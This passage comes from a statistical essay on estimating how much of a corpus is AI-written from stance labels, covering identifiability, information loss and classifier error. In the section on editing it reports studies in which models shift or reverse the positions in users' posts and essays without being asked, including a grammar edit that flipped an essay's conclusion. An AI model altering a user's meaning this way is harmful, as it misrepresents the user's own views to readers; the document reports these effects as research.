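Hirose and colleagues prove a more general result that doesn't require a reference corpus of human or AI text. It uses two unlabeled corpora with different AI shares, and two features that are independent within human text and within AI text. For example, in the corpora with AI shares of 10% and 40%, the features are the positions on two issues. The second corpus is 31.8% neutral on each issue and 10.81% neutral on both. A researcher canblend the two corpora's percentages in any proportion, including negative ones, which extends the line between them in both directions. The positions are independent at only two points on that line, one with 25% neutral on each issue and one with 42%. These are the human and AI distributions,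 and the locations of the two corpora between them give the AI shares of 10% and 40%. To tell which distribution is human and which is AI, the researcher only needs to know which corpus has more AI text.

Both corpora can come from the same month, which avoids the error from using an old human reference. However, human opinion must be the same in both, and the estimates become less accurate as the two AI shares get closer. In the ICLR 2024 reviews, the estimated AI share was much higher among reviewers who never replied to authors than among those who replied often. That gap makes the two groups useful to compare, but reviewers who never reply may also be harsher or less interested, with or without AI, so human opinion may differ between the groups.

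The signal is also weak. In 10,000 texts, the two-issue example gives 739 texts that are neutral on both issues instead of 713, and chance alone typically changes that difference by about 20. A violation of independence can easily have a larger effect. If the correlation between the two positions among AI texts were 0.1 instead of zero, the equation would give an AI share of 5.4% instead of 10%. People's opinions on related issues are usually correlated, and a model that follows one user's instructions throughout a text probably produces correlated positions too.

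Unlike irreducibility, independence has consequences that researchers can check. Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026), in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence*, extend the method to several corpora and more than two components, and use held-out texts to test whether the features are independent in each reconstructed component. The test can rule out a proposed solution, but it can't prove that the true components are independent. With only two issues and two labels each, there is nothing left to test, because finding the solution uses all the information. A third issue would make a test possible, because each pair of issues should give the same α.

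### Knowing who wrote some of the texts

Another option is to find out who wrote the texts with one particular label. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, replace the anchor with knowledge of the posterior probability, which here is the chance that a text is human-written given its label. For a single label, their result reduces to

1 − α = (chance that a text with label k is human) × rₖ/pₖ.

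An anchor is the special case where this chance is 100%. In the running example, 92.1% of the non-neutral texts are human-written. Multiplying 92.1% by 0.733/0.75 gives a human share of 90%, so the AI share is 10%.

An upper limit on the chance that a text that isn't neutral is human-written is also useful. If a researcher could establish that this chance is at most 95%, the lower bound on α would rise from 2.3% to 7.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such information could come from an annotator who is expert on only some kinds of cases. For stance, it might come from drafting histories, or from interviews with a random sample of people who took one side. The information would have to be reliable, since people who conceal their AI use would make the texts look more human and lower the estimate. A researcher who could learn the authorship of a random sample of all the texts could estimate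 α directly, without stance labels.

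## Whether AI-assisted writing has a stable stance distribution

The label formula, (r − p)/(q − p), needs a value for q, the label shares of AI texts. Researchers must set q beforehand because many combinations of α and q fit the same counts, and the value must be fairly accurate. In the running example, where 25% of human texts and 42% of AI texts are neutral, the estimate stays within two points of the true 10% only if the assumed q is between 39% and 46%. Prompted texts could supply such a value if the mix of stances in AI-assisted writing were much the same across models and tasks. The relevant studies conflict even on whether AI makes writing more or less neutral.

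### When the model chooses the position

The best evidence for a stable q comes from requests that name a topic but give no opinion. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) took 212 political issues and 3,916 request templates, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations with chatbots, combined them into prompts, and ran a large sample of the prompts on eight models from late 2024. On more than 70% of the issues, each model took the same stance in at least half of its responses, and that stance was mostly the same across models. A researcher who didn't know which of these models people used would therefore lose little accuracy by estimating q from any one of them.

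However, the usual stance depends on the issue. GPT-4o-mini's responses were mostly neutral on 69 issues, mostly favourable on 67 and mostly unfavourable on 44, and no stance had a majority on the other 32. Researchers would therefore have to measure q separately for each proposition. A more serious problem is that the models would take any stance on most issues when prompted, so their default stances give q only for people who request a text without saying what they think.

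Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the US to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o-mini, to use as they chose. Of those with access, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and 27 had it generate much of their text. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than in the group without AI, according to stance labels from GPT-4o. The light users' essays stayed close in meaning to those of the group without AI.

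A 68.9% rise from 25% gives 42%, as in the running example, but 27 essays are far too few to establish q. If 42% of them were neutral, a 95% interval would run from about 23% to 61%. The essays also all answer the same question and were written with help from the same model.

The heavy users also selected themselves. People without a firm view on money may be more willing to let a model write their essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Random assignment partly checks for this, because the 55 people with access should have held the same views on average as the 45 without. With the shares in the running example, if 42% of the heavy users had been neutral from the start, only about 9% of the light users could have been neutral for the average to be 25%. The light users' essays were similar to those of the group without AI, which is evidence against such a large difference, but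 the groups are too small to rule out a smaller one.

### When the user assigns the position

In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the user tells the model which position to take. They gave a model a debate proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five stances from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The model wrote an argument of up to 100 words. In a separate session, the same model read the argument and picked the stance the argument expressed. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each stance on each of 112 propositions, with nine models.

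With default settings, GPT-4.1 recovered the assigned stance most often, at 68.6% on average, while GPT-5.4 reached 59.3%. GPT-5.4 recovered "agree strongly" 99.6% of the time and "disagree strongly" 98.2% of the time, but "agree" only 14.7% and "disagree" only 13.6%. It labeled most of the moderate arguments as the stronger version of the same view. Some of this drift arises when the model reads the argument, since human readers often chose a different label from GPT-5.4 for the same text.

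This exaggeration doesn't affect a study that uses only the labels "for", "neutral" and "against". Merging the strong and moderate stances raises GPT-5.4's rate from 59.3% to 92.3%. Most of the remaining drift comes from neutral arguments becoming opinionated. The table applies the measured rates to a group of writers in which 25% are neutral and the rest are divided evenly among the other four stances.

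| Model | Neutral texts that stay neutral | Other texts that become neutral | Resulting neutral share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 31.3% | 0.0% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.3% | 0.0% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.7% | 1.1% | 18.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.0% | 0.1% | 20.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.1% | 1.9% | 22.7% |
| gemma-3n-E4B | 92.0% | 10.2% | 30.7% |

The three models not shown would give neutral shares between 10% and 17%. Eight of the nine models would therefore make writing less neutral, and only gemma-3n-E4B, a small open model from Google, would make it more neutral.

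A model's settings also affect its rates. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to check its work as an impartial reviewer would and raised its reasoning effort to medium, its average rate rose to 77.5%. Its rate for "agree" rose from 14.7% to 72.2%, but its rate for neutral arguments fell from 70.3% to 60.7%. A company could therefore change q by changing a default setting, even if its users did nothing differently.

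### When the model edits a post

Many people write a text themselves and ask a model to improve it. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, imitated this with tweets and single-sentence arguments on 13 contested topics. They told nine models to turn these into polished posts while keeping the author's voice and meaning, and used a set of classifiers to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Gemma 3 12B's edits moved the tweets towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. The other models showed broadly similar patterns.

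The main analysis leaves out posts that changed sides, because users would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicts them. This restriction makes sense for studying how far opinions move, but it removes every change that a for/against label could detect. If no published post changes sides, editing doesn't change the label shares.

Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with these posts included and found the same overall pattern. The posts that changed sides mostly moved in the direction of the model's bias:

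| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, for to against | Gemma 3 12B, against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna, for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against to for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

Suppose that half of all human posts about feminism are in favour. After editing by Gemma, 80% would be in favour, compared with 59% after editing by GPT-5.6 Luna. If Luna edited 10% of the posts in a corpus and a researcher used Gemma's figure for q, the estimated AI share would be 3%. If Gemma edited that 10% and the researcher used Luna's figure, the estimate would be 34%. On atheism, the two models shift stance in opposite directions, although Luna rarely changes a post's side.

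Asking a model for its opinion wouldn't solve the problem, because the correlation between stated opinion and editing bias across models and topics was only 0.41. On atheism, the models stated favourable opinions, but their edits tended to shift posts against it.

A model asked to correct an essay's grammar can also change its argument. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. One student wrote that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, and Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The researchers report that the edits tended to favour self-driving cars, but they give examples of changed claims instead of a count.

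Writers may not catch such changes. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 UK adults to rate their agreement with political propositions, list their reasons and write a paragraph on each proposition. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time.

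Other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. On a 100-point scale, the writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident with AI than without it. The three models had similar effects, which favours a stable q, but the effects depended on what the writer supplied. Across 20 rated qualities, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only the agreement rating and 4.8 points when it rewrote a full paragraph.

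### More neutral or more extreme?

The essay experiment suggests that AI makes writing more neutral, while *Stance Drift* and the study of readers' perceptions suggest that it pushes moderate views towards the extremes. The essay experiment and *Stance Drift* both include GPT-4o-mini, so a difference between models can't explain their disagreement. If 25% of human texts are neutral, the essay experiment implies that 42% of GPT-4o-mini's texts are neutral, while *Stance Drift* implies 18.7%.

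The difference more likely comes from what people asked the model to write. Someone who asks for an essay on whether money leads to happiness may get one that presents both sides, while someone who tells the model what to argue is more likely to get a forceful version of that argument. This explanation fits the perception study, where participants always indicated their opinion to the model. But the essay experiment was small, so chance or the choices of its heavy users could account for part of the difference.

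A researcher who measures q on the wrong task can get the direction of the effect wrong. In the running example, using GPT-5.4's 17.6% from *Stance Drift* would give

α = (0.267 − 0.25)/(0.176 − 0.25) = 0.017/(−0.074) = −23%.

The maximum likelihood estimate would then be zero, and a larger corpus would only make the researcher more confident in it. The reverse mistake, assuming that 42% of AI texts are neutral when 17.6% are, would also give an estimate of zero, because a corpus with a 10% AI share would be 24.3% neutral.

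Real corpora probably contain AI texts of both kinds. Suppose 30% of the AI texts came from open-ended requests and 42% of those were neutral, while the other 70% argued an assigned position and 17.6% of those were neutral. Overall, about 25% of the AI texts would be neutral, the same share as among the human texts. The neutral share of the whole corpus would then be about 25% no matter how much of it was AI-written.

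### Editing as a change of stance

Even if an AI tool always worked in the same way, q would vary between topics. Let Tᵢⱼ be the probability that a text with stance i before AI editing has stance j afterwards. The table of these probabilities, T, is the stance transition matrix, and each of its rows adds up to one. If p lists the label shares of texts before editing, the shares afterwards are

q = pT.

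Putting this into the mixture formula gives

r = (1 − α)p + αpT = p(I + α(T − I)),

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every stance unchanged.

Suppose a tool keeps 90% of neutral texts neutral and makes 26% of other texts neutral. In the running example, 250 of 1,000 texts start neutral, and 225 of them stay neutral. Of the other 750, 195 become neutral. The total is 420, the same 42% as before.

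The table applies the same tool to topics that differ in how neutral people are. The last column shows the estimate of a researcher who knows what share of human texts are neutral on each topic but always assumes that 42% of AI texts are.

| Human texts that are neutral | AI-edited texts that are neutral | Target corpus at α = 10% | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32.4% | 12.2% | 7% |
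| 25% | 42.0% | 26.7% | 10% |
| 40% | 51.6% | 41.2% | 58% |
| 50% | 58.0% | 50.8% | 0% |
| 72.2% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0% |

A researcher who knew T could calculate the right q for each topic, so measuring T would be more useful than measuring q. But knowing T wouldn't help when 72.2% of human texts are neutral. Out of 1,000 human texts, the tool makes 72 neutral texts opinionated and 72 opinionated texts neutral, which leaves the totals unchanged. The labels contain no information about α whenever pT = p, including when editing never changes a text's stance (T = I).

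Polarization can also leave the totals unchanged. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed millions of comments from Reddit's largest political forum. After ChatGPT's release, liberal authors' comments became more liberal and conservative authors' comments more conservative. If nobody changes sides, the share of comments on each side stays the same, though a scale that separates moderate from strong views could still detect the change.

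The Reddit study also suggests that T depends on the conversation. Comments that showed signs of AI use tended to echo the post they answered, so the same person using the same tool might sound more liberal in one thread and more conservative in another. The evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred AI use from features such as a comment's length and predictability. They also measured political slant by comparing the comments' phrases with those in speeches to Congress, so some of the shift could reflect wording rather than opinion.

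Platforms can change T as well. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested a feature on X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain posts. Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The researchers traced most of this bias to one instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives" if necessary. The feature doesn't edit posts, but a hidden instruction could affect an editing tool in the same way.

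### Who chooses to use AI

The formula q = pT assumes that people who use AI would otherwise have expressed the same mix of opinions as everyone else, which may not be true. On Reddit, the increase in polarization was concentrated among less active users, who also showed stronger signs of AI use. The reviewers who submitted AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026 had also chosen to use a model.

Let s be the label shares that AI users would have produced without AI. The AI texts then have shares sT instead of pT. Suppose AI users write 10% of the texts and would have been 40% neutral without AI, while the whole population would have been 25% neutral. The people who don't use AI must then be 23.3% neutral. With the same tool as before, 51.6% of the AI texts are neutral, and the target corpus is

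0.9 × 23.3% + 0.1 × 51.6% = 26.2% neutral.

A researcher who assumes stance shares of 25% for human text and 42% for AI text would estimate that 6.8% of the text is AI-written. Replacing 42% with the correct figure of 51.6% makes the estimate worse, at 4.4%. The 25% comes from before ChatGPT and includes people who now use AI, so it no longer describes the texts that people still write themselves. Using 23.3% for those texts would give the correct estimate of 10%, but finding that figure requires knowing who uses AI.

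More generally, if the same people are writing and their own opinions haven't changed,

r = p + αs(T − I).

If AI users have unusual opinions and the tool preserves them, the AI texts differ in stance from the human ones, but the stance distribution of the whole corpus doesn't change. A researcher could measure a large gap between q and p and still estimate the AI share as zero, whatever the true share is.

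The bias is different if AI brings in people who wouldn't otherwise have written anything. The old human reference would still describe the human texts, and the correct q of 51.6% would give the correct AI share. Assuming a q of 42% would give an AI share of 15.6%. A researcher therefore needs to know both what AI users think and whether they would have written without AI.

### Field data that would settle the question

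The most useful data would pair real users' drafts before AI editing with the versions they published. Companies that build editing tools into their platforms can record both. LinkedIn, for example, offered a tool for improving posts for more than two years before discontinuing it. Researchers could use such pairs to estimate T for each topic, model and type of request, and estimate s from the drafts. They could also see how often people publish a post after AI has changed which side it takes.

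These records would miss texts that people generate elsewhere and paste in, especially when there was no draft. For those texts, researchers could ask people their position before they write, as Röttger and colleagues did.

A platform could deal with self-selection by offering an editing tool to a random half of its users. Researchers would compare everyone offered the tool with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they used it. If 10% of the texts in the first group were AI-edited and the other shares matched the running example, the groups' neutral shares would differ by 1.7 percentage points. Detecting this difference with 80% probability would take about 10,400 texts per group, which is feasible for a large platform. People in the second group might use other AI tools, so the experiment would measure the effect of this tool, not of AI in general.

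The European Union's Digital Services Act may give researchers a legal route to some of these data. It requires very large platforms to give vetted researchers access to data for studying systemic risks, which include harm to civic discourse. It is less clear whether a slight bias in an editing tool would qualify.

The decisive test would be to estimate T and s from the data for some topics and months, then predict q for others. If the predictions were usually within three or four points, a label-based estimate could be accurate enough for a case like the running example. If they missed by as much as the 23-point difference between the two GPT-4o-mini results, no single AI reference corpus would be good enough.

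## How much signal is lost between words and labels

Even if the field data existed and gave the exact label shares for human texts (p) and AI texts (q), the estimate of the AI share (α) would still have sampling error, because the target corpus contains a limited number of texts and each provides only one label. The size of that error depends on how much information each label provides about α.

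### The information in one label

A text with label k adds log[(1 − α)pₖ + αqₖ] to the log-likelihood. The slope of this term with respect to α is called the score:

(qₖ − pₖ)/((1 − α)pₖ + αqₖ).

A positive score pulls the estimate up and a negative one pulls it down. In the running example, where 25% of human texts and 42% of AI texts are neutral and α is 10%, a neutral text has a score of 0.17/0.267 = 0.64 and any other text has a score of −0.17/0.733 = −0.23. At the true α the scores average zero. Their variance is the Fisher information,

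I(α) = Σ (qₖ − pₖ)²/((1 − α)pₖ + αqₖ),

and with n texts the standard error of the best estimate is 1/√(nI). For two labels, this works out as the sampling error of the observed neutral share divided by the gap between q and p.

In the running example, I is 0.148, so 10,000 labeled texts give a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes about 68,000.

Tasche (2021), in *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift*, showed that maximum likelihood reaches this standard error in large samples and that no unbiased estimator can do better. Tasche also rewrote the information in terms of the chance that each text is AI-written, given what the researcher has observed about it:

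I(α) = (variance of that chance)/(α²(1 − α)²).

In the running example, the chance that a text is AI-written is 16% for neutral texts and 8% for the others, so it hardly varies. If the researcher knew who wrote every text, the chance would always be 0% or 100%, which is the most it can vary. Each text would then provide information of 1/(α(1 − α)), or 11.1 at an AI share of 10%, and 900 texts would be enough for a standard error of one percentage point. A stance label provides about 1/75 as much information as knowing who wrote the text.

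Tasche's formula shows that a crude label can give the right share on average but still require a very large corpus. Accuracy on individual texts therefore matters even to someone who only wants the overall share. Some researchers had argued that it matters little in that case, because false positives and false negatives can cancel out.

### Labels against ten marker words

When α is zero, the formula becomes the chi-square divergence, Σ(qₖ − pₖ)²/pₖ, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is convenient because the divergences of independent features combine by a simple rule. *Lower bounds for invariant statistical models with applications to principal component analysis* (2020) gives the combined divergence of two such features as (1 + a)(1 + b) − 1, where a and b are their separate divergences.

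For the stance label, the divergence is 0.17²/0.25 + 0.17²/0.75 = 0.154. Now take ten invented marker words, each of which occurs in 2% of human texts and 10% of AI texts. One word has a divergence of 0.08²/(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.3265. If the words occur independently, all ten together have a divergence of

1.3265¹⁰ − 1 = 15.9,

about 100 times that of the label. In a corpus with almost no AI text, the formula gives a standard error of one point for 630 texts with the words and 65,000 with the labels.

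The difference is much smaller when the AI share is 10%:

| What the researcher knows about each text | Information at α = 0 | Information at α = 10% | Texts for a one-point standard error at α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its stance label | 0.154 | 0.148 | 68,000 |
| Whether it contains any of the ten words | 1.47 | 1.24 | 8,100 |
| Which of the ten words it contains | 15.9 | 2.12 | 4,700 |
| Who wrote it | Unlimited | 11.1 | 900 |

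Labels now need about 14 times as many texts as the ten words. The ratio falls because more than half of the 15.9 comes from texts with at least four of the words, which make up 1.3% of AI texts but only three in 100,000 human ones. Even one such text would be strong evidence of AI writing in a corpus that had none, but they are common enough in a corpus that is 10% AI-written that one more adds little. The figure of 630 texts is also optimistic, because the large-sample formula is unreliable for a sample so small that it would probably contain no such text.

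The stance label is weak mainly because people and models are both often neutral. Having only two values matters less. Whether a text contains any of the ten words is also a yes/no label, and the table shows that it carries eight times as much information.

These ratios depend on the invented frequencies. If each word occurred in 5% of AI texts instead of 10%, the divergence for ten words would be 0.57, less than four times that of the label. Fifty such words would bring it back up to 8.4. Real vocabularies contain hundreds of markers, and some are strong by themselves. The word "these" alone would carry almost twice as much information as the stance label at an AI share of 10%, going by the estimates in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*.

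### Why a label can't add information

A label can't contain more information than the text it describes. Every text with the same label gets the same score, which is the average of the scores those texts would have had if the researcher had kept the full text. Averaging removes the variation in scores within each label, and that variation is the information lost. *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry* (Oda, 2026) derives this result for physics experiments, where a detector records only part of what happened.

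*Information Geometry for the Working Information Theorist* (2023) states the general rule that a function of the data never has more Fisher information than the data. Tasche's paper makes the same argument for estimating proportions, although it prints its final inequality the wrong way round.

No signal is lost if the score depends only on what the researcher kept. *Information Theoretic Proofs of Entropy Power Inequalities* (2007) gives this condition in general form. Here it means that the ratio of AI to human probability must be the same for every text with a given label. The ten-word example meets this condition if the researcher keeps only the number of marker words in each text, because all ten words are equally strong evidence. Reducing the count to "any" or "none" loses information because texts with one marker and texts with three get the same label. A text with one marker is 2.3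 times as probable under the AI distribution as under the human one, and a text with three is 69 times as probable.

Stance labels fall far short of the condition. A neutral text full of marker words and a neutral text with none have very different chances of being AI-written, but they get the same label. Classification errors usually reduce the information further.

### When words cluster

Real words don't occur independently. If the ten markers always appeared together, they would carry only as much information as one of them. At an AI share of zero, that is 0.33, about twice as much as the label carries. Ten words can never carry less than this, because data on all ten includes the data on any one.

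Suppose, in a less extreme and more realistic case, that a tenth of human texts come from writers who like these words, so that each marker occurs in 11% of their texts and 1% of other human texts, which still averages 2%. At an AI share of zero, the information in the ten words falls from 15.9 to 2.4, because texts with many markers are no longer so rare among humans. At 10%, it falls only from 2.12 to 1.72, and labels still need about 12 times as many texts as the words do. The words' hundredfold advantage therefore depends heavily on independence, unlike their advantage at moderate AI shares.

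Clustering also biases the word-based estimator, because it treats words as independent, and more data can't remove this bias. In this example, it would estimate an AI share of 4.6% for a corpus with no AI text and 11.9% for one with a true share of 10%. Liang and colleagues also found overestimates at low shares, though much smaller ones. Clustering may be one of several causes of those overestimates.

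A single label avoids this problem because the researcher measures its shares directly. The yes/no question of whether a text contains any marker also avoids it, and keeps 1.51 of the 1.72 units of information in the clustered example. With more than about 18,000 texts, the stance estimate would have a smaller typical error than the word-based one, because the word-based estimate's bias doesn't shrink as texts are added. But that comparison assumes the stance estimate's reference shares are exactly right, and a one-point error in the human neutral share would outweigh this advantage.

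### One label per document

Another advantage of words is that a researcher can count them in every sentence. Liang and colleagues tested their estimator on whole reviews as well as sentences. For ICLR 2023 reviews with a true AI share of 10%, they estimated 11.6% from whole reviews and 10.5% from sentences, and the largest error was 1.7 points either way. Having fewer units did little harm because each review still contributed all its adjectives, whereas with stance it would contribute only one verdict.

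The next table uses the real numbers of reviews at four conferences. The last column shows the 95% intervals that stance labels would give, assuming the running example's shares and an AI share of 10%.

| Conference | Reviews | Interval from words | Interval from stance labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 27,992 | ±0.2 points | ±3.0 points |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 14,389 | ±0.2 points | ±4.3 points |
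| EMNLP 2023 | 6,419 | ±0.5 points | ±6.4 points |
| CoRL 2023 | 759 | ±0.7 points | ±18.5 points |

Both columns cover only sampling error. If that were the only error, stance labels could be used to distinguish a 10% share from zero at the three larger conferences but would be useless at CoRL.

Labels also could not replace words in studies of single papers. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* reports that its sentence-based estimates correlate with the scores of AI detectors. With only one stance label per paper, the maximum likelihood estimate would be 100% for every neutral paper and 0% for all others.

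Labeling each sentence's stance would provide more data points, but they would largely repeat one another. If the labels of any two sentences in a text had a correlation of 0.5, 20 sentences would provide about as much information as two independent ones.

### Using the classifier's scores

A stance classifier usually produces a probability for each label before choosing one, and keeping those probabilities is the simplest way to recover some information. In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) measured how much this can help when the classifier predicts the category whose share the researcher wants. They compared two methods. The first, from Lipton, Wang and Smola, counts the classifier's final choices and corrects the counts with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier assigns each label to texts of each true category. The second calibrates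 the classifier's probabilities so that, for example, 70% of the cases given a probability of 70% belong to the category, then uses them to estimate the share by maximum likelihood.

On simulated data, handwritten digits and small photographs, maximum likelihood had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower than the confusion-matrix method, depending on how far the shares had shifted. That is roughly the improvement expected from 2 to 10 times as much data. When Garg and colleagues ran maximum likelihood with only the classifier's final choices and the confusion matrix, its advantage disappeared. They concluded that the confusion-matrix method is inefficient because it uses the classifier's output too coarsely, not because of how it fits the shares.

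The simulation also sorted the probabilities into bins. With four or more bins, the probabilities retained more information than the final choices, and the error kept falling as the number of bins grew. However, the simulation used the true probabilities. A researcher must estimate the share of texts in each bin, so narrow bins can overfit when reference data is limited.

The gain may be smaller for stance. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, a more confident prediction of the digit "7" is stronger evidence that the digit is a 7. A stance classifier's confidence that a text is "against" is evidence of authorship only if AI and human texts with that label get different scores. They might, since a model may state its position more clearly than a person, but nobody has measured how much information about α this would add. Training the classifier to predict authorship from the full text would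 add more, but it would then be an AI detector rather than a stance classifier.

### Finer scales

A finer scale can reveal differences that the usual three labels hide. Suppose human texts are 45% for a proposition, 25% neutral and 30% against, and AI texts have exactly the same shares but express their positions more strongly:

| Stance | Human texts | AI texts |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for | 20% | 35% |
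| Mildly for | 25% | 10% |
| Neutral | 25% | 25% |
| Mildly against | 15% | 6% |
| Strongly against | 15% | 24% |

With three labels, the information is zero, so no corpus is large enough to estimate the AI share. With five, the information is 0.31 at an AI share of 10%, twice that of the running example. The shifts that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured on a scale from 0 to 1 could also leave the labels unchanged.

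Tasche's calculations suggest that such improvements matter most when the evidence is weak. They use scores that follow a bell curve in each category, and a sample of 100 with a true share of 20%. Separation is the chance that a random member of the category scores higher than a random non-member, so 50% means the scores are useless. Raising separation from 57% to 64% halves the standard error, from 40 to 20 percentage points, while raising it from 98.3% to 99.8% reduces the error only from 4.6 to 4.2 points. The labels in the running example have a separation of 58.5% (counting ties as half), so improving on them could reduce the error a lot.

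However, finer labels rely on a less stable part of AI writing. In *Stance Drift*, for example, GPT-5.4's tendency to exaggerate mild views depended heavily on its settings. A researcher who used five labels would gain precision from this exaggeration but would need to know which settings people used.

### Several issues, or words as well

Labels on several issues can together provide strong evidence. If each text addresses five issues, with independent positions and the running example's shares on each, the information per text at an AI share of 10% rises from 0.148 to 0.80. A standard error of one percentage point then requires about 12,500 texts instead of 68,000. It would require about 24,000 if half of the human writers and half of the AI texts took the same position on all five issues. If all of them did, the extra issues would add no information.

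Matching the ten independent words at an AI share of zero would require about 20 independent issues, more than most texts discuss.

The researcher could also combine the stance label with the ten words. If words and stance were independent within human texts and within AI texts, adding the label would reduce the corpus needed for a one-point standard error from about 4,700 texts to 4,400. The label therefore adds little to an estimate of α once the words are available. It would be useful only for checking the word-based estimate or measuring something that words don't.

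Whichever labels a study uses, it should keep the original texts and the classifier's scores where it can. Blocker and Meng (2013), in *The potential and perils of preprocessing*, point out that data reduction is usually irreversible and limits every later analysis. They add that a summary with enough information to fit a model may not have enough to test it. Counts of only two stance labels have this problem, and if a project has deleted the texts, nobody can add a third label later.

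## How classification errors pass into the estimate

The running example has so far used true stances, with 25% of human texts and 42% of AI texts being neutral. A corpus with a 10% AI share is therefore 26.7% neutral. A classifier that mislabels some texts will produce different percentages. Bias in the estimated AI share depends more on whether the classifier makes the same mistakes in the reference texts and the target corpus than on how many it makes.

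### The confusion matrix

Suppose the classifier is right 85% of the time on each label. Its confusion matrix, C, is:

| True stance | Labeled neutral | Labeled as taking a side |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 85% | 15% |
| Takes a side | 15% | 85% |

Multiplying the true label shares by C gives the observed ones. If x is the true neutral share, the classifier reports

0.85x + 0.15(1 − x) = 0.15 + 0.70x.

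It therefore labels 32.5% of human texts, 44.4% of AI texts and 33.69% of the target corpus as neutral.

### The same errors in references and target

If the classifier labels both the reference texts and the target corpus, the estimate is

α = (0.3369 − 0.325)/(0.444 − 0.325) = 0.0119/0.119 = 10%.

There is no bias, because the subtractions cancel the 0.15 and the division cancels the 0.70. Vaz and colleagues prove that this requires only the label, not the full text, to have the same distribution in reference and target texts by the same kind of author.

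Classification errors make the estimate less precise because they shrink the gap between AI and human texts from 17 percentage points to 11.9, while the sampling error in the observed share stays about the same. With 10,000 texts, the standard error of α rises from 2.6 to 4.0 percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes about 158,000 texts instead of 68,000, or 2.3 times as many (2.4 times if the AI share is close to zero).

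### Hand-coded references and a machine-labeled target

Now suppose the reference shares come from trained human coders who make no mistakes, but the classifier labels the target corpus. The researcher would compute

α = (0.3369 − 0.25)/(0.42 − 0.25) = 0.0869/0.17 = 51%,

when the true share is 10%. In a corpus of 10,000 texts, the classifier wrongly calls about 1,100 of the 7,330 side-taking texts neutral and misses only 400 of the 2,670 neutral ones. The formula treats the 700 extra neutral texts as evidence of AI. Even a corpus with no AI text would get an estimate of 44%.

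The easiest remedy is to run the classifier on the reference texts too, but this is impossible if the reference shares come from a survey or from figures published without the texts.

Tuning the classifier so that its two kinds of error cancel out works only if the share of each class is nearly the same in the target as in the training data, as Tasche (2016) found in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*. Suppose a classifier recognizes 85% of neutral texts and wrongly calls 5% of the others neutral. Its errors cancel exactly when 25% of texts are neutral, as in the human reference. It would label 26.4% of the target corpus as neutral, giving an estimated AI share of 8%. That is far better than 51%, but the estimate would always be a fifth too low.

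### Error rates that change

The third case is harder to notice. The same classifier labels both sets of texts, but it wrongly calls 15% of side-taking human texts neutral in the reference texts and 17% in the target corpus. It therefore labels 34% of human texts in the target corpus as neutral instead of 32.5%, although the true share of neutral texts among them is unchanged. Dividing the extra 1.5 points by the gap of 11.9 points gives an estimated AI share of 13% for a corpus with no AI text. If the true AI share is 10%, the estimate is 21%, which is 11 points too high.

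A two-point rise could easily happen if the company behind a language model updates it or the researcher rewords the prompt. *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* (2026) found that adding background about a tweet to the prompt moved labels mostly towards "for" and "against". Using one fixed model and prompt for all the texts prevents this kind of change, but it doesn't help if the texts become harder to classify, for instance because people have become more sarcastic about the proposal.

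Ordinary validation would probably miss such a change. Detecting a rise from 15% to 17% with 80% probability takes about 5,300 hand-labeled side-taking human texts from each period. The researcher also can't pick out the human texts in the target corpus, since their authorship is what the researcher wants to estimate. Placebo runs can reveal only changes that happened before ChatGPT's release.

*Automated Content Misclassification Causes Bias in Regression* shows that when a statistical model uses machine-made labels, errors that depend on the outcome under study can bias the result in any direction. A larger dataset doesn't remove this bias. Of the 48 studies it reviewed that classified text by machine, only nine discussed misclassification and one corrected for it.

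### Correcting a stance share

If the researcher knows the error rates, recovering the true stance share is simple algebra. Write *sensitivity* for the share of neutral texts that the classifier labels neutral, and *specificity* for the share of other texts that it labels as taking a side. Then

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

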